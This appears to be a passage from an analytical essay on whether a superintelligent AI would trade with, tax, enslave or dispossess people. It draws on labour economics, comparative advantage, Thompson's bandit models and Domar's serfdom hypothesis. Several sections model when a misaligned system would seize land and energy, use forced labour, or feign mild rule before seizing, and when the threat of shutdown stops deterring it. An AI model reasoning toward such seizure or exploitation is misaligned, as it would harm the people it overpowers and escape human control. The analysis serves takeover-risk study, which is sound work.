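Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. That is towards the slow end of the table. He has seen how slowly a robot business can expand. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where a company called Starship was delivering lunches with small wheeled robots, and he wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.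 Lee suspects that repairs, human help and thin profits slowed it. A superintelligence would have the same trouble with repairs, but thin profits would not deter it if it wanted the robots for its own purposes.

Materials and energy might slow growth further. One commenter on *The Industrial Explosion* argues that the prices of both would soar as soon as robot factories needed them in bulk. Davidson and Hadshar answer that resource shortages have never capped economic growth in the past. Another reader objects that for most of history people lived at the limit of what their land could feed. A third points out that a solar panel needs time to collect enough energy to make another panel. Present panels take about a year, so factories that ran on them could not double every few weeks. The reply is that better technology might remove this limit, since duckweed, a small water plant, doubles in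 a day or two on sunlight alone.

Davidson and Hadshar think doubling times might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. They calculate that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion humanoid robots, if each used as little energy as a human body. At today's efficiency, solar panels would have to cover about a quarter of the planet's surface to collect that much, nearly as much as its entire land area. Growth on that scale would displace people, but their labour would have stopped mattering long before then.

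The likelihood of forced labour depends on the time between AI systems that can direct people and robots that can replace them. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be fully self-sufficient by early 2036, and could be within five years of her writing. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at under 10 per cent, and his median estimate is 50 years. Some readers of *The Industrial Explosion* suppose that a superintelligence would need only one laboratory and a few days to develop molecular machines, in which case it would hardly need human workers.

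Of these estimates, the one of a few days is the least supported, because it assumes that a system could invent a new kind of manufacturing with almost no slow experiments. Lee's median is based on real robot companies, but human engineers ran those companies for profit, without help from a superintelligence. A period of between a few years and two decades seems more likely than either. That is long enough for a system to have a use for forced workers, but much shorter than the centuries that slavery and serfdom lasted.

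### Whether people would remain useful for simple tasks

The ecologist Salvador Pueyo argued in 2019 that human workers might keep an advantage in simple tasks even after machines could do them, because people use little energy and billions of them already exist, whereas robots have to be built. Both points have some merit. A person's food supplies about 120 watts on average, and there are at least 80,000 people for every humanoid robot made by 2025.

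People's energy advantage over robots shrinks once the land needed to supply that energy is counted. Solar panels capture at least 20 times as much of the sunlight as crops do, so a robot could use 20 times as much power as a person, or about 2,400 watts, without needing more land. It could also work through the night on stored electricity, while a person needs food energy for all 24 hours of the day but works for perhaps eight or ten.

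A stronger argument is that many people already exist, which would matter most while robots were scarce. But tractors and lorries replaced working horses even though the horses already existed and farmers could grow their feed. According to Huxiu's *AI驯化人，是不是人驯化狗的下一集？* (2026), a Chinese article that compares people's future under AI with the history of domestic animals, the United States had 26 million working horses in 1915 and 3 million in 1960. The number halved about every 14 years on average. People also had to build those tractors and lorries, whereas robots in Forethought's second stage would build their own successors.

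## What human labour would be worth beside labour that can be copied

A superintelligence with robots that could build more robots would no longer need people, but it might still have a use for them. Employers often pay someone for work they could do better themselves, because their own time is worth more elsewhere. Economists explain this with comparative advantage, an idea they usually credit to the early nineteenth-century English economist David Ricardo. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than anyone else would. Even a person who is worse than everyone else at everything has a comparative advantage in something.

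### Trade with a fixed number of copies

Suppose an AI copy, with the robots it needs, can make 100 designs or 100 machine parts in an hour, while a person can make 1 design or 10 parts. The copy is better at both jobs, but each part made means giving up one design for the copy and only a tenth of a design for the person.

If the number of copies is fixed and all of them are busy, both sides gain when the person makes parts and trades them for designs. Suppose the person makes 10 parts in an hour and trades them for 5 designs. Working alone, the person would have made 1 design in that hour. A copy would need six minutes to make the 10 parts and could make 10 designs in that time, so the AI side gives up 5 designs instead of 10. Both sides gain at any exchange rate between a tenth of a design and one design per part.

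An hour of the person's work is valuable here because it frees six minutes of a copy's time, and nobody can get those six minutes any other way.

### The ceiling on wages

Now suppose that anyone can run another copy for $0.50 an hour, including computing power, electricity and the use of a robot. The new copy makes 100 parts an hour, so each part costs half a cent. Nobody will pay a person more than that for the same part, so someone who makes 10 parts an hour can earn at most 5 cents an hour. Making designs instead would bring in half a cent an hour, so the person still has a comparative advantage in making parts, even though the work pays almost nothing.

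The general rule is:

highest hourly wage = hourly cost of a copy × (human output per hour ÷ AI output per hour)

The ratio should come from the job where the person compares best with the AI. The table gives the ceiling for different costs and abilities.

| Hourly cost of a copy | Person produces a tenth as much | Person produces a hundredth as much |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 5 cents | 0.5 cents |
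| $5 | 50 cents | 5 cents |
| $50 | $5 | 50 cents |

If food and shelter cost $5 a day and people work ten hours, the subsistence wage is 50 cents an hour. At 4 cents an hour, the buyer of the parts saves a cent and the worker earns 4 cents more than by sitting idle. Both gain from the trade, but the worker still starves. The essay *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* draws the same distinction: comparative advantage implies that some human labour will stay valuable, but nothing about wages, the number of jobs or who receives the gains.

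The ceiling also limits what a forced worker is worth. An hour of forced labour yields the same 10 parts, which the system could make for 5 cents. If keeping the worker alive costs 50 cents per hour worked, the system loses 45 cents an hour even though it pays no wage. The calculation changes only for work that machines cannot yet do, such as the repairs a system would need before it had enough robots.

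### Scarce computing power

The best-known case for well-paid human work in a world of superior AI is *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith (2024). Smith accepts that AI may become better than people at every task, but argues that computing power will always be limited and that people don't need any of it to work.

He imagines an amount of computing power that could do $1,000 worth of medicine or $2,000 worth of electrical engineering in an hour. A human doctor does $200 worth of medicine in an hour. Using the AI as a doctor would mean giving up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medicine, so it makes sense to leave the medicine to the human. The choice depends on the AI's opportunity cost, which is the value of the best other thing it could be doing.

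Smith's example fits the wage ceiling once the cost of a copy includes this opportunity cost. If five of the human doctor's appointments are as good as one of the AI's, the ceiling on her fee is a fifth of $2,000, or $400. Her patients would pay no more than $200, so competition from AI doesn't lower her fee. Smith adds that if AI made people extremely rich, they might happily pay $2,000 to see a doctor.

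Many technologists told Smith that computing power would become too cheap for his argument to matter. He replied that the argument holds at any level of abundance, because a richer society would find more uses for AI, which would keep raising its opportunity cost. But he showed only that computing power will always have some opportunity cost, which might be low. If a copy costs $0.50 an hour, owners will keep adding copies until the last one earns about that much. A human worker has to compete with that last copy, however much the first one earns.

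Smith therefore needs a reason why people, or the AI systems themselves, could not keep adding computing power cheaply. He suggests Rock's law, the observation that the cost of a chip plant doubles every four years. Steve Newman, who writes a newsletter about AI, challenged him in *Conversation with Noah Smith*, an email exchange from March 2024. Newman asked why a ruler who cared only about material wealth would spend anything on keeping people alive when it could build more chip plants. A farm could become a solar farm, and the materials that maintain houses could go into robots. Newman pointed out that even if each new plant costs more, the world can build more of them or keep building plants of the previous generation. Smith agreed.

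By the end of the exchange, Smith and Newman agreed on more than their essays suggest. Both thought people will have plenty of work if something limits how many AI systems the world can build and run. Newman did not expect such a limit to arise naturally, but they agreed that a law could impose one by capping the energy that goes to data centres. Governments could also share out the wealth, so that people would not need jobs. Without any of these, a large part of the population could become destitute, though Smith added that this would happen only if AI replaced human skills across the board. When Smith reposted his essay two years later, he stressed that he had only ever said good jobs were possible, and wrote that the real economic danger was AI taking the land and energy that people need.

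Smith's argument is strongest over a short period. Chip plants take a long time to build, so a sudden improvement in AI could leave computing power scarce for years and keep wages high. Over decades, the argument depends on a law or a physical limit, and a superintelligence that had taken control would not be bound by the law.

### The cost of instructing and checking people

The wage ceiling assumes that a part made by a person is as good as one made by a copy, and that hiring the person costs nothing beyond the wage. Newman (2024) disputes both assumptions in *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies In a World of Strong AI*. Patients won't want a human surgeon if an AI surgeon has a higher success rate, and explaining a job to a person may take longer than having an AI do it. An employer also has to find the right person and agree on a price. Even where suitable jobs exist, they may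 change too quickly for people to learn them.

These costs can wipe out the little that human work is worth. In the example, a person makes 5 cents' worth of parts in an hour. If a copy has to spend six minutes of that hour giving instructions and checking the results, its time costs 5 cents too, and the person's work is worth nothing. Spoiled materials count as well. If each part contains 2 cents' worth of metal, a worker who ruins three parts an hour does more harm than good. With these costs, the rule becomes:

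highest hourly wage = *c* × (*h*/*a* − *s*) − *m*

Here *c* is the hourly cost of a copy, *h* and *a* are the hourly outputs of the person and the AI, *s* is the number of hours a copy spends supervising each hour of human work, and *m* is the value of the materials the person wastes in an hour.

One of Newman's readers answered that AI would be too expensive to use for ordinary jobs, because its owners would have it working on fusion power and curing diseases. That would raise *c*. But if *s* is as large as *h*/*a*, the term in brackets is zero and a higher *c* makes no difference, because it raises the cost of supervising a person as much as the cost of using AI instead. The reader's answer works only if people can do the job with little help from AI, or can supervise each other. A doctors' surgery with its own human nurses and managers might meet this condition, but a worker who needs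 constant direction through an earpiece probably would not.

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that as AI systems act more independently, the scarce resource will be the human time needed to verify what the systems have done and to take responsibility for it. Pay for work that anyone can measure would fall towards the cost of computing power, while pay for checking and vouching for results would rise. They warn that the checking role is unstable, since beginners learn to judge work by doing the routine jobs that AI is taking over, and experts who record what they know are helping to train their replacements.

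Human checking is valuable to people who want to know whether they can trust an AI system. A superintelligence pursuing its own purposes would not need it unless it thought people could catch mistakes it would miss.

### Work that people value because a person does it

The ceiling may not apply to some jobs because customers want a human to do them. The essay *On comparative advantage and AGI* gives professional sport, entertainment and companionship as examples. No number of AI copies can replace a human sprinter for spectators who want to watch humans race. Catalini and colleagues also expect work to survive where its value comes from status and human connection.

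In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that the human touch is irreplaceable. He imagines an AI therapist that knows its patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour, and asks whether the patient would still insist on a human. He thinks people might prefer a human to an equally skilled AI, but that enough computing power could make up for the difference.

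Even if he is wrong about this, the work needs customers who can pay. Suppose a barber and a singer in the town beside the data centre each pay the other $50 a week, and both have to buy their food from the system that runs the data centre. Passing the $50 back and forth gets them no food unless the system wants a haircut, a song or the dollars. If the townspeople own the farmland, or shares in the data centre, they have something to sell and can spend the proceeds on singers and barbers. Human company can therefore support many jobs if people own valuable things, but very few if a system with no interest in human company owns everything.

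### Horses, land and energy

Horses also had a comparative advantage, in pulling things, but tractors and lorries replaced most of them. In Smith's account, the main problem was that horses needed stables on expensive urban land and a great deal of human time, and motor vehicles made both more profitable to use in other ways. Food was a smaller problem because it became cheaper. *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes that people still keep horses for pleasure, but far fewer of them, and that no economic law guarantees as many jobs as there are people who want them.

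Ricardo himself described this danger, though in his example horses replaced men. In a chapter on machinery added to a later edition of his *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*, he imagined a farmer who employs a hundred men and finds that he would get a larger harvest by feeding horses with the food that now goes to fifty of them. The farmer would switch to horses, and the men would be worse off unless his income grew enough to employ them as well as the horses.

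A simple calculation shows how land could pull wages down even while total output soared. Suppose that a country's output is proportional to the square root of its land multiplied by its labour, that AI copies count as labour, and that markets pay labour and land what each adds to output. If copies increase the labour a hundredfold on the same land, then:

- output rises tenfold
- the rent on land rises tenfold
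- the wage for the same work falls to a tenth.

Better technology could reverse the fall. If it made the same land and labour ten times as productive, the wage would return to its original level. Smith cites a model by Korinek and Suh in which scarce land and energy push wages down over time and AI-driven innovation pushes them up. The outcome depends on which effect grows faster, and the calculation doesn't show which will.

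Smith thinks that governments would stop AI from taking the energy people need to live, whereas nobody protected horses. But he admits that markets have sometimes left people short of necessities. Large farms use most of the Colorado River's water, at times leaving nearby households with too little, and historians think that growing crops for sale worsened a famine that killed millions in India in the late nineteenth century. Newman replies that Smith has changed the subject, because his argument began with economics and now rests on the expectation that governments won't let people starve.

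The most important difference between people and horses is that people can own property. A person who owns land gains when AI drives up its price, and may live well on the rent without working. People who own only their ability to work can vote, but are otherwise in much the same position as the horses.

### Restrepo's model

Restrepo's model expresses these arguments mathematically. It divides work into many kinds, each of which can be done by people or computers. For each kind, *α* is the computing power needed to do as much as a person does in an hour. For physical work, *α* includes the energy and machinery that the computers need. Restrepo assumes that AI advances until *α* is finite for every kind of work, meaning that enough computing power could replace anyone, and that the world's computing power, *Q*, grows without limit.

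He then divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work is work the economy needs more of to keep growing, and he suggests it may include producing food and energy. Supplementary work is useful, but the economy can grow without more of it. He suggests it may include crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and academic economics.

His first result is that computers eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. If AI made all the designs and people all the parts, and computing power kept growing while the number of people didn't, the world would end up with ever more designs and the same number of parts. At some point it would pay to have AI make parts as well. This is consistent with comparative advantage, although the theory might seem to imply that each side should specialise. In Ricardo's theory, when a very large country (here, AI) trades with a small one (people), the large country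 may make both goods, and its costs then set their relative price.

Once computers do every kind of work, an hour of human labour is simply a substitute for *α* units of computing power. If all work is bottleneck work and *L* is the number of hours people spend on each kind of it, total output becomes:

output = *A* × (*Q* + the sum of *α* × *L* over all kinds of work)

*A* is the output that one more unit of computing power produces, and it settles at a constant value. Workers earn the most by choosing the work that would take the most computing power to replace, which pays *A* × *α* an hour. This is the same kind of ceiling as in the earlier example, where a copy needs six minutes to make 10 parts and six minutes of computing power costs 5 cents. People doing supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than the ceiling, because otherwise someone would automate it.

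Since *Q* grows and human labour does not, workers' share of income approaches zero. Restrepo compares total computing power with that of human brains, using estimates of 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second per brain. At the upper figure, eight billion brains come to 8 × 10<sup>27</sup>. If the world's computers reached 10<sup>30</sup>, workers would receive at most 0.8 per cent of all income. Restrepo puts present capacity at about 10<sup>21</sup>, equal to 1,000 to 100,000 brains, so on these figures computing power is still very scarce. But nobody knows how much computing power a program would need to replace a particular worker, and some tasks, such as arithmetic on a pocket calculator, take far less than a brain has.

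A small share of a vast income can still be a good wage, and Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If a small group of workers left the AI economy and lived as people did before, they would produce what they used to. In a competitive economy that already uses its resources as well as possible, their move cannot raise total output, so their wages in the AI economy must add up to at least what they would produce outside it. This result is for workers as a whole, and some could still lose.

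It is compatible with a wage of 5 cents an hour if the price of goods falls along with the cost of copies. In Restrepo's model, labour and computing power are the only scarce things, so cheap copies mean cheap food, and 5 cents may buy more than a day's wage used to. In the earlier example, food and shelter still cost $5 a day, as they might if land stayed expensive. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if other resources are scarce, because the group that left would have to compete with the AI economy for land and materials. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AI could help increase the supply of energy and land. He also argues that wages and rents together would still rise, and that people own the land as they own their labour. Anyone without land would need some of that rent from those who have it.

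This future could arrive gradually or abruptly. If computing power limits automation, total wages rise steadily as more of it becomes available. If the missing piece is the programs, companies automate each job as soon as they learn how, and the pay of people who do that job can drop suddenly. People who do work that machines still cannot do may earn very high wages until that work is automated too.

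Restrepo, who sits on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, takes his title from the last step of the argument. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the economy he models, hardly anyone would notice. Workers would also lose the threat to strike, which has long been one of their main ways to bargain.

### When firms staffed only by people survive

People rarely compete with machines as individuals. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, examines how human workers would fare if they could combine their skills in firms. It distinguishes an agent's competence at tasks from its ability to coordinate with others. Competence makes a firm of any size more productive, while coordination determines how large the firm can grow before its members get in each other's way.

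The paper's example is an economy of six coders, six writers and two coordinators. Each coder scores 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and each writer scores 1 at coding and 9 at writing. The paper measures a team by the harmonic mean of its average scores at the two tasks, which is low if either average is low. A coder alone scores 1.8, but a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at both tasks and scores 5. An AI system could therefore have a higher combined score than every one of these people and still score lower than a team of them.

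The paper then assumes that firms can rent any number of identical AI copies at a cost of 1 each, and that people who don't work get 0.25. The table shows the resulting wages as multiples of the cost of a copy.

| AI available to firms | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| As good as the average person working alone | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but only average at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

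In the second case everyone still has a job, but copies have made the product cheaper and people's skills less scarce. In the third, coordinators earn more than specialists because they make large numbers of very competent copies work better together. That advantage disappears if AI learns to coordinate well. At the threshold of superintelligence the coordinators are out of work, while the coders and writers still have jobs in a small market. Imas and colleagues emphasise that they do not consider what happens if the superintelligence improves further.

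The condition for survival is simplest when firms employ either people or AI but never both. If firms of both kinds are operating and all the people have the same abilities, the human wage is:

wage = cost of a copy × (output per person in the best human firm ÷ output per copy in the best AI firm)

This is the same ceiling, but it compares teams instead of individuals. Human-only firms survive as long as this wage is higher than what people could get without working. When it falls below that level, they all close at once. In one of the paper's examples, where people get 1 without working, employment among the specialists drops from twelve to zero as AI coordination passes a critical point. Where people and AI work in the same firm, the firm may instead replace its human staff gradually. If AI is better than any combination of people at everything, including coordination, and a copy costs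 no more than the lowest wage a person will accept, every firm uses only machines.

Good teamwork can therefore keep people employed for longer than comparing individual humans with individual AIs would suggest. Present AI systems seem to coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that imply doubling the number of AI agents on a job raises output by only about 40 to 60 per cent. But if AI firms doubled their output per copy at the same cost, the wage that human firms could pay would halve, and there is no obvious reason for a superintelligence to stop improving at the level the paper considers.

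### The assumption that property rights hold

Restrepo's model and *Organizing Intelligence* both describe competitive markets, in which a firm must pay for the labour, land or computing power it uses. This assumes that somebody enforces property rights, including people's ownership of their own labour. It also leaves open who the owners are. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out the returns, which could make everyone rich even if wages were tiny. Smith assumes that people own the AI and receive its profits, but he lists as worth worrying about the possibility that AI might demand to own its means of production.

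The models also assume that people have an alternative to a job that pays too little. In *Organizing Intelligence*, those who refuse to work still receive 0.25. A superintelligence that controlled the food supply could reduce that figure to zero. People would then accept any wage that kept them alive, but the superintelligence would offer one only if their work was worth that much to it. If it could take what it wanted, the ceiling would still limit what a worker was worth to it, but it would not have to pay workers for their work or owners for their land.

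## When force would pay better than trade

A superintelligence that could take whatever it wanted would still have to decide whether it would gain more by robbing people or by trading with them. Economists have studied the same choice among bandits, feudal lords and dictators. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), the economist Henry Thompson applies their models to AI and argues that even a very powerful system with no concern for people would often gain by taking less than it could.

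Thompson considers a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It needs zinc, which people own, and it can either buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson says the same reasoning holds if it needs human labour. He works through four cases in which people have progressively less power over the system.

### Punishing theft

In the first case, a government can still punish the system by fining it, limiting its electricity and computing power, or cutting off its internet access. The system gains most by stealing without being punished, less by buying, and least by stealing and being punished. It therefore buys if it expects punishment. It will expect punishment only if punishing it would leave people better off than putting up with the theft.

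Suppose the system in the data centre beside the town steals zinc worth 50 to the townspeople, who can get it back by shutting the data centre down for a week. If they would lose 30 from the shutdown, they will do it, and a system that foresees this will buy the zinc instead. But if the hospital and the waterworks have come to rely on the data centre, the townspeople may lose 80 from a shutdown, and they will let the system keep the zinc. The threat of a shutdown therefore weakens as people come to depend on the system, even if they are still able to shut it down.

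Thompson accepts that people would tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime because perfect policing would cost too much. A system could exploit this by stealing a little at a time. If people lose 20 from each theft and 30 from each shutdown, no single theft is worth punishing, but after ten thefts they have lost 200. People could punish the first few at a loss to deter the rest, but his first model has only one round, so it cannot show whether that would work.

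### Moving to a rival system

In the second case no government can punish the system, but several equally strong systems each control their own territory. If one of them steals everything, people move part of their production to a neighbour that takes less. It can avoid this by skimming, which means taking a smaller amount each year and leaving people enough that they stay. Thompson calls the result a "market for theft", in which the systems compete for people by taking less from them.

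Landowners in sixteenth-century Russia competed for peasants in much this way, according to the economist Evsey Domar's *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), published in 1970 as *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom*. Magnates attracted peasants with privileges and protection. Lesser landowners, who held their estates in return for military service, lost workers to them and pressed the government to stop peasants from moving. The government gradually did so, and by the middle of the seventeenth century the peasants were serfs. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein and Ogilvie, 2017) describes a similar arrangement in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, where the crown forbade landlords to attract serfs by reducing the forced labour they demanded.

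Competition protected workers in these countries only until the state stopped it. Superintelligences might similarly agree to stop competing, and Thompson allows for this by next considering a world with no escape. If the neighbouring systems were copies with the same goal, they might never compete, because zinc obtained by any of them would serve that goal.

### A ruler with a stake in what people produce

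In the third case, a single system dominates and people have nowhere to flee. Thompson relies on what the political economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest, a ruler's stake in its subjects' output. If the system takes everything this year, people have little reason to make much zinc next year. It may do better to tax them, taking part of the zinc every year and giving nothing in return.

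Let *S* be what the system gets by taking everything once, *s* what it gets in each later year after doing so, and *T* what it gets each year from taxing. The discount factor *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the system values next year's zinc against this year's. The two policies are then worth:

taxing for ever = *T* + *δT* + *δ*²*T* + … = *T* / (1 − *δ*)

seizing now = *S* + *δs* + *δ*²*s* + … = *S* + *δs* / (1 − *δ*)

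Taxing is at least as good when the first total is no smaller than the second. Multiplying both by (1 − *δ*) gives *T* ≥ (1 − *δ*)*S* + *δs*, which rearranges to:

*δ*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right-hand side is what the system gains this year by seizing instead of taxing. Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 30 and *s* is 5. The condition becomes 95*δ* ≥ 70, so the discount factor must be at least 0.74. A system with a discount factor of 0.9 would value taxing at 300 and seizing at 145, so it would tax. At 0.5, the values would be 60 and 105, so it would seize.

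Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, because software has no natural lifespan and can keep backups of itself. But its patience would also depend on whether it expected to stay in power. If it cared about next year as much as this year but saw a 30 per cent chance each year of a rival overthrowing it, its discount factor would in effect be 0.7, and it would take by force rather than trade.

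In Thompson's model, a patient system might also commit itself to a fixed tax or to fair procedures, because people who trusted the limits would produce more. The model also implies that some proposals for safer AI might backfire. Several researchers have suggested building systems that care only about the near future, since these should be less likely to seek power or resist shutdown. But if such a system did gain power, it would have a strong incentive to plunder.

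### When machines could use the land better

All this assumes that *T* is greater than *s*, meaning that people who are left with something produce more for the system than it could get after ruining them. Thompson defends the assumption in a footnote by appealing to comparative advantage. This defence, like Noah Smith's, works only while computing power is scarce, and it gives no reason to think that people would be the most profitable use of the land they live on.

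Thompson does not make the following extension to the model. Suppose the system fills the seized land with solar panels, robots and computers running its own copies, instead of leaving it to its impoverished owners. If this brings in 40 a year, the condition becomes 60*δ* ≥ 70, which requires a discount factor of at least 1.17. A discount factor cannot exceed 1, so people would not be protected however patient the system was. The table shows how the result changes with *s* when *S* is 100 and *T* is 30.

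| Yearly income after a seizure (*s*) | Lowest discount factor at which taxing wins | Value of taxing at 0.9 | Value of seizing at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.74 | 300 | 145 |
| 20 | 0.88 | 300 | 280 |
| 29 | 0.99 | 300 | 361 |
| 40 | none | 300 | 460 |

In the last row, greater patience increases the advantage of seizing over taxing. At a discount factor of 0.99, seizing is worth 4,060 and taxing 3,000, a difference of 1,060, up from 160. Once machines can use the land better than people can, the worst outcome therefore requires only that people can neither punish the system nor leave. Thompson concludes that the system must also be impatient, but that condition is unnecessary in this case.

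The result also depends on how much a seizure uses up. An *S* of 100 is plausible if conquest takes few resources, but not if it takes a long war followed by years of construction. If the war and construction used up 200, the system would lose 100 in the first year instead of gaining 100. With *s* still at 40, a system with a discount factor of 0.9 would go on taxing, because taxing is worth 300 to it and seizing 260. A system with a discount factor of 0.99 would seize, because taxing is worth 3,000 to it and seizing 3,860. The short-sighted system is safer in this case, which reverses Thompson's warning. Whether it is wise to build short-sighted systems therefore depends on how useful people would be to them and how hard people would be to remove.

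Income after a seizure would probably start low and rise as robots became plentiful. Suppose seized land would yield 5 a year until the tenth year and 40 a year from then on, and that the seizure itself brings in a one-off 100 whenever it happens. At a discount factor of 0.9, seizing now is worth 267, taxing for ever is worth 300, and taxing for ten years and then seizing is worth 356. The system would therefore rule mildly for a decade before seizing the land, and its subjects might mistake the mild rule for a permanent arrangement.

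### Refusing to produce

In Thompson's fourth case, the system has only one opportunity to take anything from people, perhaps because many rival systems have a weak claim to the same zinc. With no future income to protect, it seems certain to steal. Thompson's solution, drawn from Peter Leeson's study of bandits in late precolonial west central Africa, is for people to refuse to produce a surplus. If they make only enough zinc for their own use, there is almost nothing to steal, and the system would do better to leave them alone or to pay in advance for zinc they haven't made yet.

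The system pays in advance if *β* ≥ *I*/*E*. Here *E* is what the zinc is worth to it after paying, *I* is what it earns by ignoring people and doing something else, and *β* is its discount factor for the wait. If *E* is 10 and *I* is 8, *β* must be at least 0.8.

Thompson presents this as the bleakest case, but in his own ranking, people who are paid in advance do better than people taxed by a dominant system. This is because he lets people here decide how much to produce, while in the third case he gives them no choices. Forced labour would remove the choice of how much to produce. Zinc cannot be stolen before it is mined, but a slave-owner can force people to mine it. The threat also works only if people can feed themselves while they refuse to produce. Farmers could do that for a long time, but the town's electricians could not if the system controlled their food.

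### The slave-owner's calculation

Thompson discusses enslavement only in his conclusion, as a version of the third case. The system becomes a "rational slave-owner" that takes people's output without paying the market price. A patient system would provide food, healthcare and education whenever these increased what it could extract over time, and it would avoid torture that reduced output.

He accurately calls this a shield against gratuitous cruelty, but the protection is limited. The same calculation would favour any cruelty that made people work harder, and it gives no reason to feed those too old or ill to work. It also doesn't explain why the system would enslave people rather than tax or pay them. Domar answers that question for farming societies.

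His hypothesis is that bondage pays where land is plentiful and workers are scarce. If anyone can start a farm on empty land, a landowner has to pay a labourer at least what he could earn on his own farm, which leaves the landowner nothing. In the strict version of the hypothesis, a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who do not work, but never all three. Russia's conquests along the Volga opened up good empty land just when the state needed to support a large army from the rents of estates. The state kept the free land and the landowners, and took away the peasants' freedom. In the early nineteenth century, Russian writers still ranked landowners by how many peasants they owned and seldom mentioned the size of their estates.

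Domar also gives a rule for when an owner would free his slaves. Let *P*f and *P*s be what a free worker and a slave produce, *W*f the free worker's wage and *W*s the cost of keeping a slave alive. The owner frees the slave only if:

*P*f − *P*s > *W*f − *W*s

Free workers may be far more productive than forced ones, but this does not end slavery if the extra cost of hiring them exceeds the value of their extra output. In the invented figures below, a forced worker produces three-fifths as much as a free one and costs 5 to keep.

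| Situation | Left over from a free worker | Left over from a forced worker |
|---|---|---|
| Workers are scarce | 20 − 18 = 2 | 12 − 5 = 7 |
| Workers are plentiful | 8 − 5 = 3 | 4.8 − 5 = −0.2 |
| Copies do the same work very cheaply | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.6 − 5 = −4.4 |

The second row matches Domar's account of how bondage can end even if owners' moral views don't change. As the population grows, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave. Owning people then becomes "pointless", and owners free them as long as wages stay low.

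### Evidence from Europe, and what copying would change

The Black Death is the best-known difficulty for the hypothesis. After 1348 the plague killed so many people that land became plentiful everywhere in Europe, but serfdom did not return to the west. Domar admits that his hypothesis is of little use here. He suggests that English landowners could not agree on a policy because those who had lost most of their peasants wanted other landowners' peasants to be free to move to their land. Other exceptions include the American North, where free land produced family farms instead of serfdom, and Ukraine, where the Russian state imposed serfdom in the eighteenth century after free land had run out. Landowners need a government that is willing to coerce workers, and the hypothesis does not predict when they will have one. Conning's *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom and the Roads to Agrarian Capitalism*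 turns the hypothesis into a formal model in which the outcome also depends on technology and on who owns the land at the start.

As Klein and Ogilvie recount, many historians abandoned the hypothesis because the same plague weakened serfdom in some countries and strengthened it in others. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky revived it in 2011 with a model in which a shortage of workers has two opposite effects. The shortage raises the price of what the landlord sells, so each hour of forced work is worth more to him and he uses more coercion. But it also raises what serfs could earn elsewhere, for instance in a town. Serfs with better alternatives work less hard for the landlord, so he gains less from coercing them. Which effect is stronger can differ between countries.

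Klein and Ogilvie tested this on 11,349 Bohemian villages, using a 1757 tax register. The villages all had the same crown and laws, so differences in government could not explain the results. Villages with more land per worker owed more forced labour. The effect was moderate, and it was larger when they also counted the work of the serfs' animals. They also found support for the idea that serfdom lasted in eastern Europe partly because its towns were too weak to offer serfs a better life. This is good evidence that scarce labour encourages coercion where the law already allows it, though it comes from one country and one year.

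Copying software would act like an enormous increase in the number of workers, so it would reverse both of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's effects. Forced work would be less valuable because its output would sell for less, and people who had lost their other jobs would be easier to force. The model does not determine which effect would be larger at first, but the second would stop growing once people had no alternatives left, while the value of their work could keep falling.

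In Domar's account, wages could not stay below subsistence for long without the population shrinking. Competition from copies can keep human wages below that level indefinitely. In the third row of the table, there is therefore even less reason to hold people in bondage than in the second, but free workers are no longer assured a living wage.

The exception is work that machines cannot yet do, such as repairs. As the system copied itself, it would need more of this work, and human technicians would become scarce relative to its data centres, as peasants were scarce relative to land in Russia. The technicians' wages would soar, and Domar expects bondage to be profitable under these conditions.

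Even so, skilled repair work is hard to force. Suppose a free technician produces 100 and demands a wage of 80, while a forced one costs 5 to feed and 15 to guard. Force pays better than hiring only if the forced technician produces more than 40. A forced technician who kept quiet about a failing transformer could easily produce less than that.

### Why gains from trade do not prevent a seizure

Some writers have taken comparative advantage as a reason to trust powerful AI, since both sides gain by trading. The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong disputes this in *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* with an example about hamburgers and cat videos. A person uses 10,000 joules of energy to make either one. An AI system uses 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person makes a video and trades it for two hamburgers, the person saves 10,000 joules and the system saves 10.

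With the person's 10,000 joules, however, the system could have made 500 videos. It would rather trade than do nothing, but it would much rather have the energy. Armstrong adds that if the person could make a hundred videos a day and the world lasted only that day, the system would try to seize the energy even with a one in 50,000 chance of success.

That figure seems to leave out the trade the system would lose if the attempt failed. A hundred trades save the system 1,000 joules, enough for 50 videos, while a successful seizure brings in 50,000 videos. If losing the trade were the only consequence of failure, a seizure would be worth attempting with a chance of success of at least one in a thousand. That threshold is still tiny, which supports Armstrong's point that trade alone deters almost nothing.

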